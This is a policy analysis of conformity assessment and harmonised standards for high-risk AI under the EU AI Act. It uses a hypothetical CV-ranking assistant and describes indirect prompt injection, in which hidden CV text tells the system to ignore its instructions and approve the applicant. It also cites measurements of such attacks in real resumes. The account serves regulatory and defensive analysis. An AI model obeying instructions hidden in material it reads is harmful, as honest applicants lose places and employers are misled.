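# Conformity assessment and harmonised standards for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act, and what they leave untested

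## What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, sets transparency duties for some systems, such as those that generate synthetic images, and leaves most AI software alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. The heaviest obligations apply to high-risk AI systems, which could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights when used in areas such as surgery, hiring or policing. Before a company sells such a system in the EU or puts it into use there, it must show that the system meets a set of legal requirements, through a procedure called conformity assessment.

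The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) merges the changes into the full text of the Act.

### A product-safety law

The Act takes its method from EU product-safety law, which covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The legislator sets only essential requirements, which describe a result and leave open how to reach it. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but gives no number. European standards bodies supply the technical detail in harmonised standards, which they write at the Commission's request. Providers may prove compliance without following these standards. But if a provider follows a standard that the Commission has cited in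 the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. This is known as a presumption of conformity.

The provider then carries out the conformity assessment, alone or with an outside examiner depending on the type of system. It signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which can be digital for software provided online. By signing the declaration, the provider assumes legal responsibility for compliance, and Annex V requires the declaration to state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility".

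This division of labour makes the Act depend heavily on the standards. A lift engineer can look up the load a cable has to bear, but at the end of 2026 a provider that wants to know what "appropriate" robustness means for a language model has almost nowhere to look it up and must decide for itself.

### Two ways to become high-risk

Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk class. Under one, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the existing product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. The European Commission's introductory page on the law, *AI Act*, includes AI in robot-assisted surgery among its examples. A surgical robot is a medical device, Annex I lists the medical device regulation, and a fault in the software that guides the instrument could injure the patient.

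The 2026 amendments narrowed this route. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or improves efficiency does not count, even inside a regulated product. The amendments also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which also covers cars, aircraft and trains. Only a small part of the Act applies directly to Section B products, and the equivalent AI requirements are to come through each sector's own legislation.

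The other route is Annex III, which lists uses, whatever the technology, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Point 4(a) covers recruitment systems, including those that "analyse and filter job applications", and the Commission's page gives CV-sorting software as an example. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Article 6 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when this exemption applies. Systems that profile people are never exempt. In EU data protection law, profiling means evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their likely performance at work, by automated means, which includes scoring job applicants with software.

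### What providers and deployers owe

Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies the risks of normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduces them to an acceptable level, and tests the system against metrics and thresholds it has fixed in advance.
- Article 10, data: the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
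- Article 11, documentation: a technical file, complete before the system goes on sale and kept up to date, must demonstrate compliance.
- Article 12, logging: the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 13, transparency: the instructions for use must tell the deployer what the system is for, how well it performed in testing and where its limits lie.
- Article 14, human oversight: people must be able to monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
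- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must perform at an appropriate level in all three respects, and do so consistently over its lifecycle.

The provider is responsible for nearly all of this. The provider is the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Besides meeting the seven requirements, the provider must run a quality management system, complete the conformity assessment before launch, register most Annex III systems in an EU database, keep its documentation for ten years, and correct or withdraw any system that does not comply.

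Article 26 gives the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, fewer duties than the provider. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's operation, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. When an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that the system is being used. The deployer does not have to repeat the provider's tests, so an employer that buys a CE-marked hiring tool depends on whatever the provider chose to test. A deployer that puts its own name on a system, or modifies it substantially, legally becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

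### When the rules apply, and why they are late

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to the products in Annex I. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

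The European Union's legislators explained the delay in the recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles. They wrote that standards were late, as were governance and conformity assessment frameworks in the member states, and that this had made compliance more burdensome than expected (recital 2). Alternative guidance was also late, as were common specifications, the technical rules the Commission may adopt itself when suitable standards are missing (recital 40). They concluded that keeping the old date would have jeopardised an effective start and risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

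The legislators changed the dates because providers had no agreed way to prove that they met the requirements. They did not argue that the requirements were too strict, and recital 2 expressly keeps the level of protection. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, although in recital 40 the legislators urge the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time.

Systems placed on the market before these rules apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, and recital 39 extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. A provider that launched a hiring tool in November 2027 and left its design unchanged would not need a conformity assessment for it. If the tool was intended for public authorities, however, it would have to comply by 2 August 2030.

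### Ordinary errors and attacks

A safety behaviour is something a system is meant to do, or refuse to do, to prevent harm. For example, an email assistant is meant to ignore instructions hidden in a message it is summarising. An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or crafted to make a system fail, whether or not it looks normal.

Testing a system on typical inputs can give a fair estimate of how often it makes accidental errors, but it can miss failures that an attacker causes deliberately. Suppose a system misreads one CV in a thousand because of unusual page layouts. A test on a large sample of typical CVs will estimate that error rate fairly well. Now suppose that a certain hidden sentence also makes the system award top marks every time. If no CV in the sample contains that sentence, the measured accuracy will still be 99.9 per cent, even though any applicant who knows the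 sentence can use it to get top marks.

An ordinary test estimates the average failure rate on typical inputs. Attackers choose their inputs, so the failure rate that matters is the one on the worst input they can find with the time and knowledge they have. They can also retry after a failure and share whatever works.

Article 15 of the Act deals with errors and attacks in separate paragraphs, and Recital 76 describes cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions of performance. Whether someone is trying to cause the disruption makes a great difference to a tester.

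### An example: the recruitment assistant

An imaginary recruitment assistant that ranks job applicants can serve as an example. Its provider is a software company that uses another company's general-purpose language model rather than training its own. Its deployers are employers. An employer enters the criteria for a vacancy and uploads the CVs. For each CV, the assistant combines the provider's instructions, the employer's criteria and the text of the CV into a prompt, and the model returns a score with a short explanation. The assistant sorts the applicants by score, and a recruiter reads the list from the top.

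The provider states in the instructions for use that the assistant is intended to rank applicants for a vacancy by how well their CVs meet the employer's criteria, in support of a recruiter who decides whom to interview. This purpose places the assistant under point 4(a) of Annex III, so it is high-risk from 2 December 2027, and its provider assesses it without any outside body.

The assistant has four safety behaviours:

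- It ignores instructions that it finds in a CV.
- It scores applicants only on the employer's criteria, and not on sex, age or ethnic origin.
- It keeps one applicant's data out of what it writes about another.
- It alerts the recruiter to concealed text and does not reject the applicant by itself.

It is hard to make a language model ignore instructions in a CV. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. An adversarial input that carries instructions is called a prompt injection, and it is indirect when the instructions are in material the system reads and do not come from its user. Database software can keep commands separate from data, but a language model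 predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks the provider's sentences as instructions and the applicant's as content. David C concludes that developers can reduce the risk but may never remove it, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The most likely attackers are applicants, who are entitled to submit a CV but not to instruct the software that reads it. People who publish ready-made templates and tutorials help them. An employment agency paid per placement would also have a motive. None of them needs access to the assistant beyond the upload form.

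Attempts of this kind already happen. Zhang, Jia, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, ran a detector over 196,682 real CVs and flagged 2,030, about 1 per cent, for hidden injections. In validation, 86.1 per cent of the detector's flags were correct. If that rate held for the whole collection, about 1,750 of the flagged CVs contained injections, not counting any the detector missed. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University report on the study, adds that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. For ethical reasons, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring outcome, so the study does not show how many attempts succeeded.

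*ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on defending CV screening, summarises controlled experiments in which injected self-promotion improved an applicant's rank when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used the technique. The advantage collapsed once many did. Many screening tools first sort a CV into fields such as education and experience, and *ResumeShield* cites a finding that invented qualifications can work more reliably against these tools than injected commands. An invented degree might also fool a human reader, so an attack on the system is not always clearly distinct from an ordinary lie.

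The harm falls mainly on other applicants. If 300 people applied for a post and 1 per cent of CVs contained injections, three CVs would carry hidden text. If all three injections worked and the recruiter read only the top ten CVs, three honest candidates could lose their places without learning why, and the employer might interview weaker people. Defences can also do harm. Kingery notes that some applicants in the Duke study may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text. If an assistant rejected every flagged CV, these applicants would be turned down for text they did not know was there.

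## Choosing the assessment route

Article 43 of the Act determines whether anyone outside the company checks the tests that a provider runs before launching a high-risk system. Honest job applicants, for example, depend on these tests to keep them from losing an interview to someone who hid text in an application. Whether an outside check is required depends on what the system is for, whether it belongs to a regulated product and, for some systems, whether the provider has followed European standards. The provider answers these questions itself.

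The Act has two assessment procedures of its own. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider assesses its own system. Under the Annex VII procedure, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. A notified body is an independent assessment organisation that a member state has designated and notified to the Commission. For regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law that covers the product.

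### Listed uses other than biometrics

Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for every area listed in Annex III except biometrics (points 2 to 8), whether or not the provider has followed any standard. It offers no stricter alternative. A hiring-software company that wants an outside opinion can pay a private laboratory to run adversarial tests on its product, but it cannot get a notified body's certificate under the Act.

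### Biometric systems

Point 1 of Annex III covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by biometric traits or infer their emotions. Their providers can choose between internal control and a notified body, but only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. The text of the provision in the European Commission's *Article 43* names the situations in which a provider must use a notified body:

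- No harmonised standard exists and no common specification is available.
- A harmonised standard exists, but the provider has not applied it or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has published the standard with a restriction. In this case the notified body is compulsory only for the restricted part.

A provider may normally choose any notified body. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will put the system into service, a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already on the market, takes the notified body's place. The 2026 amendment added a separate arrangement for companies that build a biometric system on their own general-purpose model. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office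 is responsible for assessing these systems before launch. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

### Regulated products

The provider of a surgical robot follows the assessment procedure in the medical device regulation, which then also covers the essential requirements of the AI Act. The 2026 amendment added a check of the quality management system that the AI Act requires. Manufacturers can build this system into the quality management system they already run under the product law.

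*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at the German Accreditation Body, describes these borrowed procedures. The Body checks the competence of assessment organisations. Most of the product laws in Section A of Annex I draw on eight standard modules, lettered A to H, which differ in how far they involve an outside body. The two laws on medical devices have their own procedures. Jacobs and colleagues argue that using the product laws to determine which AI systems count as high-risk fails to take proper account of risks specific to AI. They also question whether some of the procedures are suited to assessing AI.

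Some product laws, including EU toy law, let a manufacturer avoid the outside examiner by applying harmonised standards to all of the law's requirements. Article 43(3) keeps that option for a product containing a high-risk AI system, such as a toy, only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications "covering all requirements set out in Section 2", the part of the Act that contains Articles 9 to 15, so standards that covered everything except cybersecurity would not be enough.

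The amended paragraph then seems to weaken the new condition. It states that a high-risk classification "does not affect the choice" of procedure that product law gives the manufacturer, and that manufacturers need not choose third-party assessment just because a product has an AI safety component. EU legislators repeat this in recital 20, where they reject the idea that such products must automatically go to a notified body. The better reading is that manufacturers that meet the condition keep the choice. Reading these sentences as a release from the condition would leave the words "only if" in the same paragraph with no effect.

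A system can also fall into both high-risk classes. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on the Annex III list and may also be a medical device. If it were only a listed use, it would need only internal control. Under the last part of the amended Article 43(3), however, the product law takes precedence, so the provider needs a notified body if the device rules require one for that software.

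Article 43 no longer applies to machinery, which the amendment moved to Section B of Annex I. A company that builds an AI safety component into an industrial press now uses only the Machinery Regulation's assessment procedures. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect Articles 9 to 15, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on standards cited under the AI Act.

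### Which routes are closed while the standards are missing

At the end of 2026, no standard cited in the Official Journal covers Articles 9 to 15, and common specifications are also late. If this is still true when the high-risk rules begin to apply, some providers will have fewer options than Article 43 appears to give them.

| Type of system | Route with no cited standard | Route once the provider applies standards covering every requirement |
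|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 | Internal control | Internal control, with a presumption of conformity |
| Biometric systems | Notified body | Internal control or notified body |
| Section A products whose law always requires an outside examiner | Notified body | Notified body |
| Section A products whose law accepts full use of standards instead | Notified body | The manufacturer's choice under the product law |
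| Machinery | Machinery Regulation only | Machinery Regulation only |

Biometric providers would be affected first, on 2 December 2027. They would all need a notified body, and few organisations have begun to qualify as one. DEKRA (2026), a testing company, announced on 10 March that it was the first certification body with accreditation for biometric AI systems under the Act. BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation two weeks later. Both accreditations came from the Netherlands, and Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports that the Dutch Accreditation Council granted DEKRA's. Accreditation confirms that an organisation is competent, but a member state must still designate it and notify it to the Commission before it can issue certificates under the Act. Without a notified body to apply to, a biometric provider could not lawfully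 launch a new system. Article 46 allows temporary exceptions only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health.

Toy makers and other manufacturers that normally avoid outside assessment have until 2 August 2028 to comply. Even if they follow every standard for their product, they could still have to apply to a notified body because of the AI inside it. A small firm would then face a cost and a wait that it had never had to plan for.

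Biometric and product companies must submit to an outside examiner when there is no standard to follow. Providers of hiring, credit-scoring or exam-marking software still assess their own systems in that case, so they decide both what counts as enough testing and whether they have done enough.

Outside examination of biometric systems may be temporary. Once the Commission cites standards that cover every requirement, Article 43 lets providers that apply them in full assess their own systems instead. Whether applying the standards is an adequate replacement for outside examination depends on how demanding they are, especially about attacks.

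### Internal control, step by step

Annex VI sets out the whole procedure for most listed uses. It takes up less than a page in Osborne Clarke's version of the Act and requires the provider to make three checks.

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. This is the set of written policies and procedures by which the company designs, tests and monitors its AI systems. Providers may scale it to their size, and small and medium-sized companies may simplify parts of it, provided the level of protection stays the same.
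2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the essential requirements. The file must describe the risk management system and explain why the chosen performance metrics suit the system. It must also list the cited standards that the provider has applied. A provider that has applied none must describe in detail how it has met the requirements instead, and at present every provider is in that position.
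3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after launch, are consistent with the documentation.

All three are checks on documents and processes. The provider tests the system earlier, under Article 9, and Annex VI does not require it to repeat any test or run a new one. Annex VI also does not require the person doing the checks to be independent of the people who built the system. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), points out in its non-binding guide that the provider remains responsible for the assessment even if it outsourced the design or production. A company that builds on someone else's language model therefore cannot leave the assessment to the model's developer.

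The provider then draws up the EU declaration of conformity. Under Annex V, the declaration must identify the system and state that it conforms to the Act. If the system processes personal data, as any hiring tool does, the declaration must state that the system complies with EU data protection law. The declaration must also cite any standards used and give the signatory's name and function. A product that falls under several EU laws needs only one declaration.

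The provider then affixes the CE marking. A digital mark must be easy to reach through the interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so buyers can tell from a missing number that no notified body was involved. AESIA describes the marking as "a key indicator (but not a test)" of conformity.

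As the last step before launch, providers of most Annex III systems register them in an EU database. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section of the database that is closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. A public entry contains the provider's contact details, the system's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, and the countries where it is available. The provider also uploads the declaration and the instructions for use. Entries in the closed section are shorter and include neither document.

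A company that considers its listed system exempt from the high-risk class skips the assessment but must still register the system. Since the 2026 amendment, the database entry for such a system no longer includes a summary of the grounds for the exemption or the list of member states where the system is available. The company must still document its reasoning, and authorities can request it, but the public can no longer read the summary.

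Internal control produces a good deal of evidence, but outsiders can see only part of it. The public can read the database entry, and deployers get the instructions for use. The technical documentation, including the test results and the provider's reasons for accepting them, stays with the provider until an authority asks for it. No outsider has to read it before the system goes on sale. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents they need, but since the 2026 amendment they must go through the market surveillance authority.

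### The route for the recruitment assistant

The recruitment assistant falls under point 4(a) of Annex III and is not part of a regulated product, so its provider must use internal control whether or not it applies harmonised standards. The AI Office has no special responsibility for the assistant because it runs on another company's model. If the model's developer sold a similar assistant, the AI Office would supervise that product after launch, but the developer would still carry out the conformity assessment itself.

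Suppose the provider's engineers collect 40 hidden-text templates from the internet, paste them into sample CVs and find that the assistant ignores 38 of them. They had set the acceptance criterion, the score needed to pass, at 90 per cent, so the assistant passes with 95. A colleague finds the file complete and consistent, a director signs the declaration, and the employer receives a CE-marked product with an accuracy figure. Annex VI doesn't require anyone to ask why 90 per cent was enough, or whether an applicant could spend an afternoon writing a new template that works.

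A conscientious provider would ask those questions itself and might hire outsiders to attack the assistant before launch, but under Article 43 its assessment would count the same as that of a competitor that stopped at 40 templates.

### The dispute over self-assessment

In recital 125 of the original Act, the EU's legislators argued for self-assessment because professional certifiers were experienced in product safety, but AI in areas such as hiring poses different kinds of risk. They therefore limited third-party assessment, "at least in an initial phase", largely to regulated products and biometrics.

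The shortage of assessors has since supported their caution. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate assessors for AI medical devices, even though medical devices already have an established system of notified bodies. If every hiring, credit and education system also needed a certificate in December 2027, providers might wait a long time for one. Providers also have to pay for outside assessment, and the fee weighs most on small companies. Recital 21 of the amendment lists lower compliance costs and less duplicated testing as aims, particularly for smaller firms and start-ups.

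Supporters can also point out that, after launch, authorities can demand the documentation, order corrections and take a system off the market. A director who signs a false declaration exposes the company to fines. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the ceilings as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for misleading information.

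How much the fines deter a company depends on its size. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two ceilings, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger firms. A recruitment-software company with €4 million in turnover could be fined at most €120,000 for failing the essential requirements, which may be less than several years of thorough attack testing would cost.

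In their joint opinion on the Commission's 2021 proposal, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for third-party assessment of high-risk AI as a general rule, because the risks of AI systems were not yet fully understood. A provider that assesses its own system also has a conflict of interest, because it chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and earns nothing from the system until it passes.

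Later surveillance is a weak substitute for an examination before launch, for two reasons. First, member states have been slow to name the authorities responsible for it. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline. Second, the people harmed by a successful attack on a system like the recruitment assistant may not notice it. They can complain to an authority and may obtain an explanation of a decision about them, but an applicant who came eleventh because three others had hidden text in their CVs has no reason to suspect it, and the employer sees only a plausible list. An authority that relies on complaints could therefore miss such an attack for years.

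Outside examination also has weaknesses. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act's reliance on private assessment bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. A body that depends on repeat business may hesitate to fail a client, and it would have no more of an agreed test for attacks than the provider does. Still, it would choose its own questions, and under Annex VII it could demand further tests or run them itself. The engineers with 40 templates would at least have to justify their number to someone who was not working to their deadline.

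The shortage of assessors is a good reason not to make outside examination compulsory for every listed use in 2027, but it is a poor reason to deny a certificate to a provider that wants one and can find a notified body with time to spare. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend the Annex VII procedure, or parts of it, to any of the uses in points 2 to 8 without a new law. Before doing so, the Commission must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity and how well internal control has prevented harm. It can easily count the notified bodies, but most of the evidence about internal control will be in the providers' own files.

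## How a standard comes to count as proof

A provider that assesses its own system has to argue that it has done enough to meet each requirement. Following a harmonised standard can spare it much of that argument. But a standard gains this legal effect only after a procedure that starts with a request from the Commission and ends with a notice in the EU's Official Journal. Private organisations do most of the work in between.

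### From request to citation

Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, sets out the procedure. The European Commission first sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three standards organisations the EU recognises. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. It issued the first request, C(2023) 3215, on 22 May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. On 23 June 2025 it repealed that request and replaced it with C(2025) 3871. The standards bodies call the two requests M/593 and M/613.

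The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects. Eight come from the essential requirements: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are quality management and conformity assessment. The current request expires on 28 February 2027. Under EU law, a standard is harmonised only if a standards body adopted it on the basis of a Commission request, so any draft unfinished on that date would presumably need an extension or a new request.

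CEN and CENELEC write the drafts in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies. According to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, seven Commission officials take part as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months.

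A finished draft goes to enquiry, in which the national standards bodies collect comments in their own countries and vote on the text. JTC 21 normally revises the draft in response to the comments. The national bodies then hold a formal vote on the revised version, and if it passes, CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.

Before a published standard has any effect under the AI Act, the Commission must assess whether it satisfies the request and the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission can use outside consultants for this, but its own staff are assessing the AI standards, using a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product,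 not the competence or resources of the company.

These criteria are hard for a standard on adversarial attacks to meet. A clause telling providers to run "suitable" adversarial tests should fail, because two careful laboratories could test the same system in different ways and reach opposite results. The Commission applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025, with about a dozen officials, and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

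If the assessment is favourable, the Commission adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. Member states and the European Parliament can still object that the standard does not fully satisfy the requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### Skipping the formal vote

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed this procedure for the late AI standards, aiming to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the changes as exceptional and temporary. JTC 21 was to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work, which would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would still comment on each draft before enquiry.

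The boards also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. JTC 21 then publishes the text without acting on the enquiry comments. It addresses them in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication.

Suppose a security researcher notices during the enquiry that a draft test uses only well-known attacks. Under the normal procedure, JTC 21 could correct the test before any provider relied on it, but under the accelerated procedure the weak test would appear in the published standard. If the Commission then cited that standard, providers that passed the test would be presumed to conform until a corrected version had gone through its own enquiry and been cited.

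Two safeguards remain. National bodies can vote at enquiry against a draft they consider seriously deficient, and if enough do, the shortcut is no longer available. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard, or cite it with a restriction. But refusal would bring back the delay that the boards wanted to avoid, so the Commission will be under pressure to accept a standard that is merely adequate. There is a reasonable case for accepting that risk, since an imperfect standard gives providers more guidance than none. The case is weaker for attack testing than for record-keeping, because attackers can also read a published standard and look for what its tests omit.

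### How far the presumption reaches

Under Article 40(1), authorities must presume that a system conforming to a cited standard, or to parts of one, meets the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A provider that follows a cited standard on logging therefore gets no presumption that its system meets the cybersecurity requirements.

A table at the back of a harmonised standard, usually Annex ZA, matches provisions of the law with the clauses that support them. If a provision is missing from the table, the standard gives no presumption of conformity for it, even if the main text discusses the subject at length. To claim the presumption for a listed provision, a provider must satisfy the clauses beside it. The presumption lasts only while the standard's reference remains in the Official Journal.

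According to the European Commission's answers on the AI standards, the presumption moves the burden of proof to public authorities, which must disprove conformity. They may do so by showing that the provider did not follow the standard, or that the system falls short of the legal requirement even though the provider did. Article 79 of the Act expressly recognises that a system may fail because the standard itself has shortcomings. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand corrective measures for a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

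The presumption of conformity would be hardest to rebut for resistance to attack. If an inspector found a hidden sentence that pushes a CV to the top of a recruitment assistant's list, that alone would not prove a breach, because Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, not resistance to every attack. If a cited standard required systems to resist, say, 95 per cent of attacks, and the provider had met that criterion, the inspector would have to show that this level was not appropriate. A lenient standard would therefore make weak systems harder to challenge than they would be with no standard.

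Using harmonised standards is voluntary, but the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that they can in practice be the only way for companies to demonstrate compliance (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, letter to the Commission, September 2025). Under the AI Act, some biometric and product companies also need to use them to avoid being assessed by an outside body.

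### The first cited standard

EN 18286:2026, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, is the first standard to complete the whole procedure for the AI Act. The Commission had considered ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management systems, but rejected it for this purpose because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard.

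| Stage | Who acts | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation request | Commission | 22 May 2023, replaced 23 June 2025 |
| Start of enquiry | National standards bodies | 30 October 2025 |
| Close of formal vote | National standards bodies | 11 June 2026 |
| Approval | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation | Commission | 14 October 2026 |

iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286* gives the date of the enquiry. Its entry for the final text, *Artificial intelligence*, records the close of a vote on formal approval, so the national bodies apparently did not use the shortcut for this standard. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, gives the dates of approval and citation and identifies the Commission's act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

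The standard took 349 days to get from the start of enquiry to citation. At that pace, another standard would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the rules for listed uses begin to apply. The process could take less time if the standard skips the formal vote, or more if there is a dispute over the Commission's assessment.

For three months after its approval, EN 18286 was a published standard with no special status under the Act. In July, BSI, the British standards body, advertised its own edition as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The claim was premature because the standard had not yet been cited, and it is too broad even after citation because the presumption covers only two provisions of the Act.

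The presumption of conformity covers two provisions. Article 17(1) lists thirteen elements of a quality management system, including a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for designing and testing the AI system, data management, incident reporting and a clear allocation of responsibilities among staff. The first sentence of Article 11(1) requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the AI system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The presumption does not cover the next sentence, which requires the documentation to demonstrate that the AI system meets the essential requirements, or the remaining paragraphs of Article 17, such as the one on scaling the quality management system to the size of the company.

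Of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, the presumption thus covers only the existence of an up-to-date file. It does not extend to risk management under Article 9 or to robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15. This is easy to overlook because a quality management system has to deal with those subjects. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), for instance, the consumer organisation ANEC notes that the standard addresses measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. A company can have procedures for all four and still sell a system that is easy to manipulate.

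CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard covers a quality management system "for organizations that provide AI systems". It regulates how a company works. A maker of recruitment assistants that has a written test procedure, names the person responsible and records the results may conform to EN 18286 and claim the presumption of conformity with Article 17(1), even if it tests only with templates from the internet. A competitor that pays specialists to invent new attacks gets the same presumption.

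A company that follows the standard can still use it as an agreed basis for checking its quality management system, the first check in the internal control procedure. A good system also makes the company more likely to schedule the security tests and keep the results.

### When the Commission may write the rules itself

If the standards bodies fail to deliver the standards, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41 through an implementing act, which a committee of member-state representatives votes on. A system that follows these specifications has the same presumption of conformity, again only for the requirements they cover.

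The Commission may use this power only if it has asked for a standard and has not received a usable one. Article 41 accepts four reasons:

- No standards body accepted the request.
- The standards did not arrive by the deadline.
- The standards do not comply with the request.
- The standards take too little account of fundamental rights.

The Commission may set its own rules only if, in addition, the Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard for the requirements in question and the Commission does not expect to publish one within a reasonable period. If a late standard on cybersecurity still seems likely to arrive reasonably soon, for example, the Commission may not replace it with its own rules. The Act does not define a reasonable period, which leaves the Commission a good deal of discretion.

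Common specifications bind providers somewhat more tightly than harmonised standards do. A provider that does not follow a harmonised standard needs only to show that it meets the law, while one that departs from common specifications must justify, under Article 41(5), that its own solution meets the requirements at least as well. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding common specifications.

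In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications at that stage but was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance is quicker to produce, but a provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity under Article 40 or 41.

### Who writes the standards, and who may read them

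The Commission gave that reply in an inquiry that began with a July 2025 complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation. The group said that private bodies were writing rules with legal effect behind closed doors and that a few large technology companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

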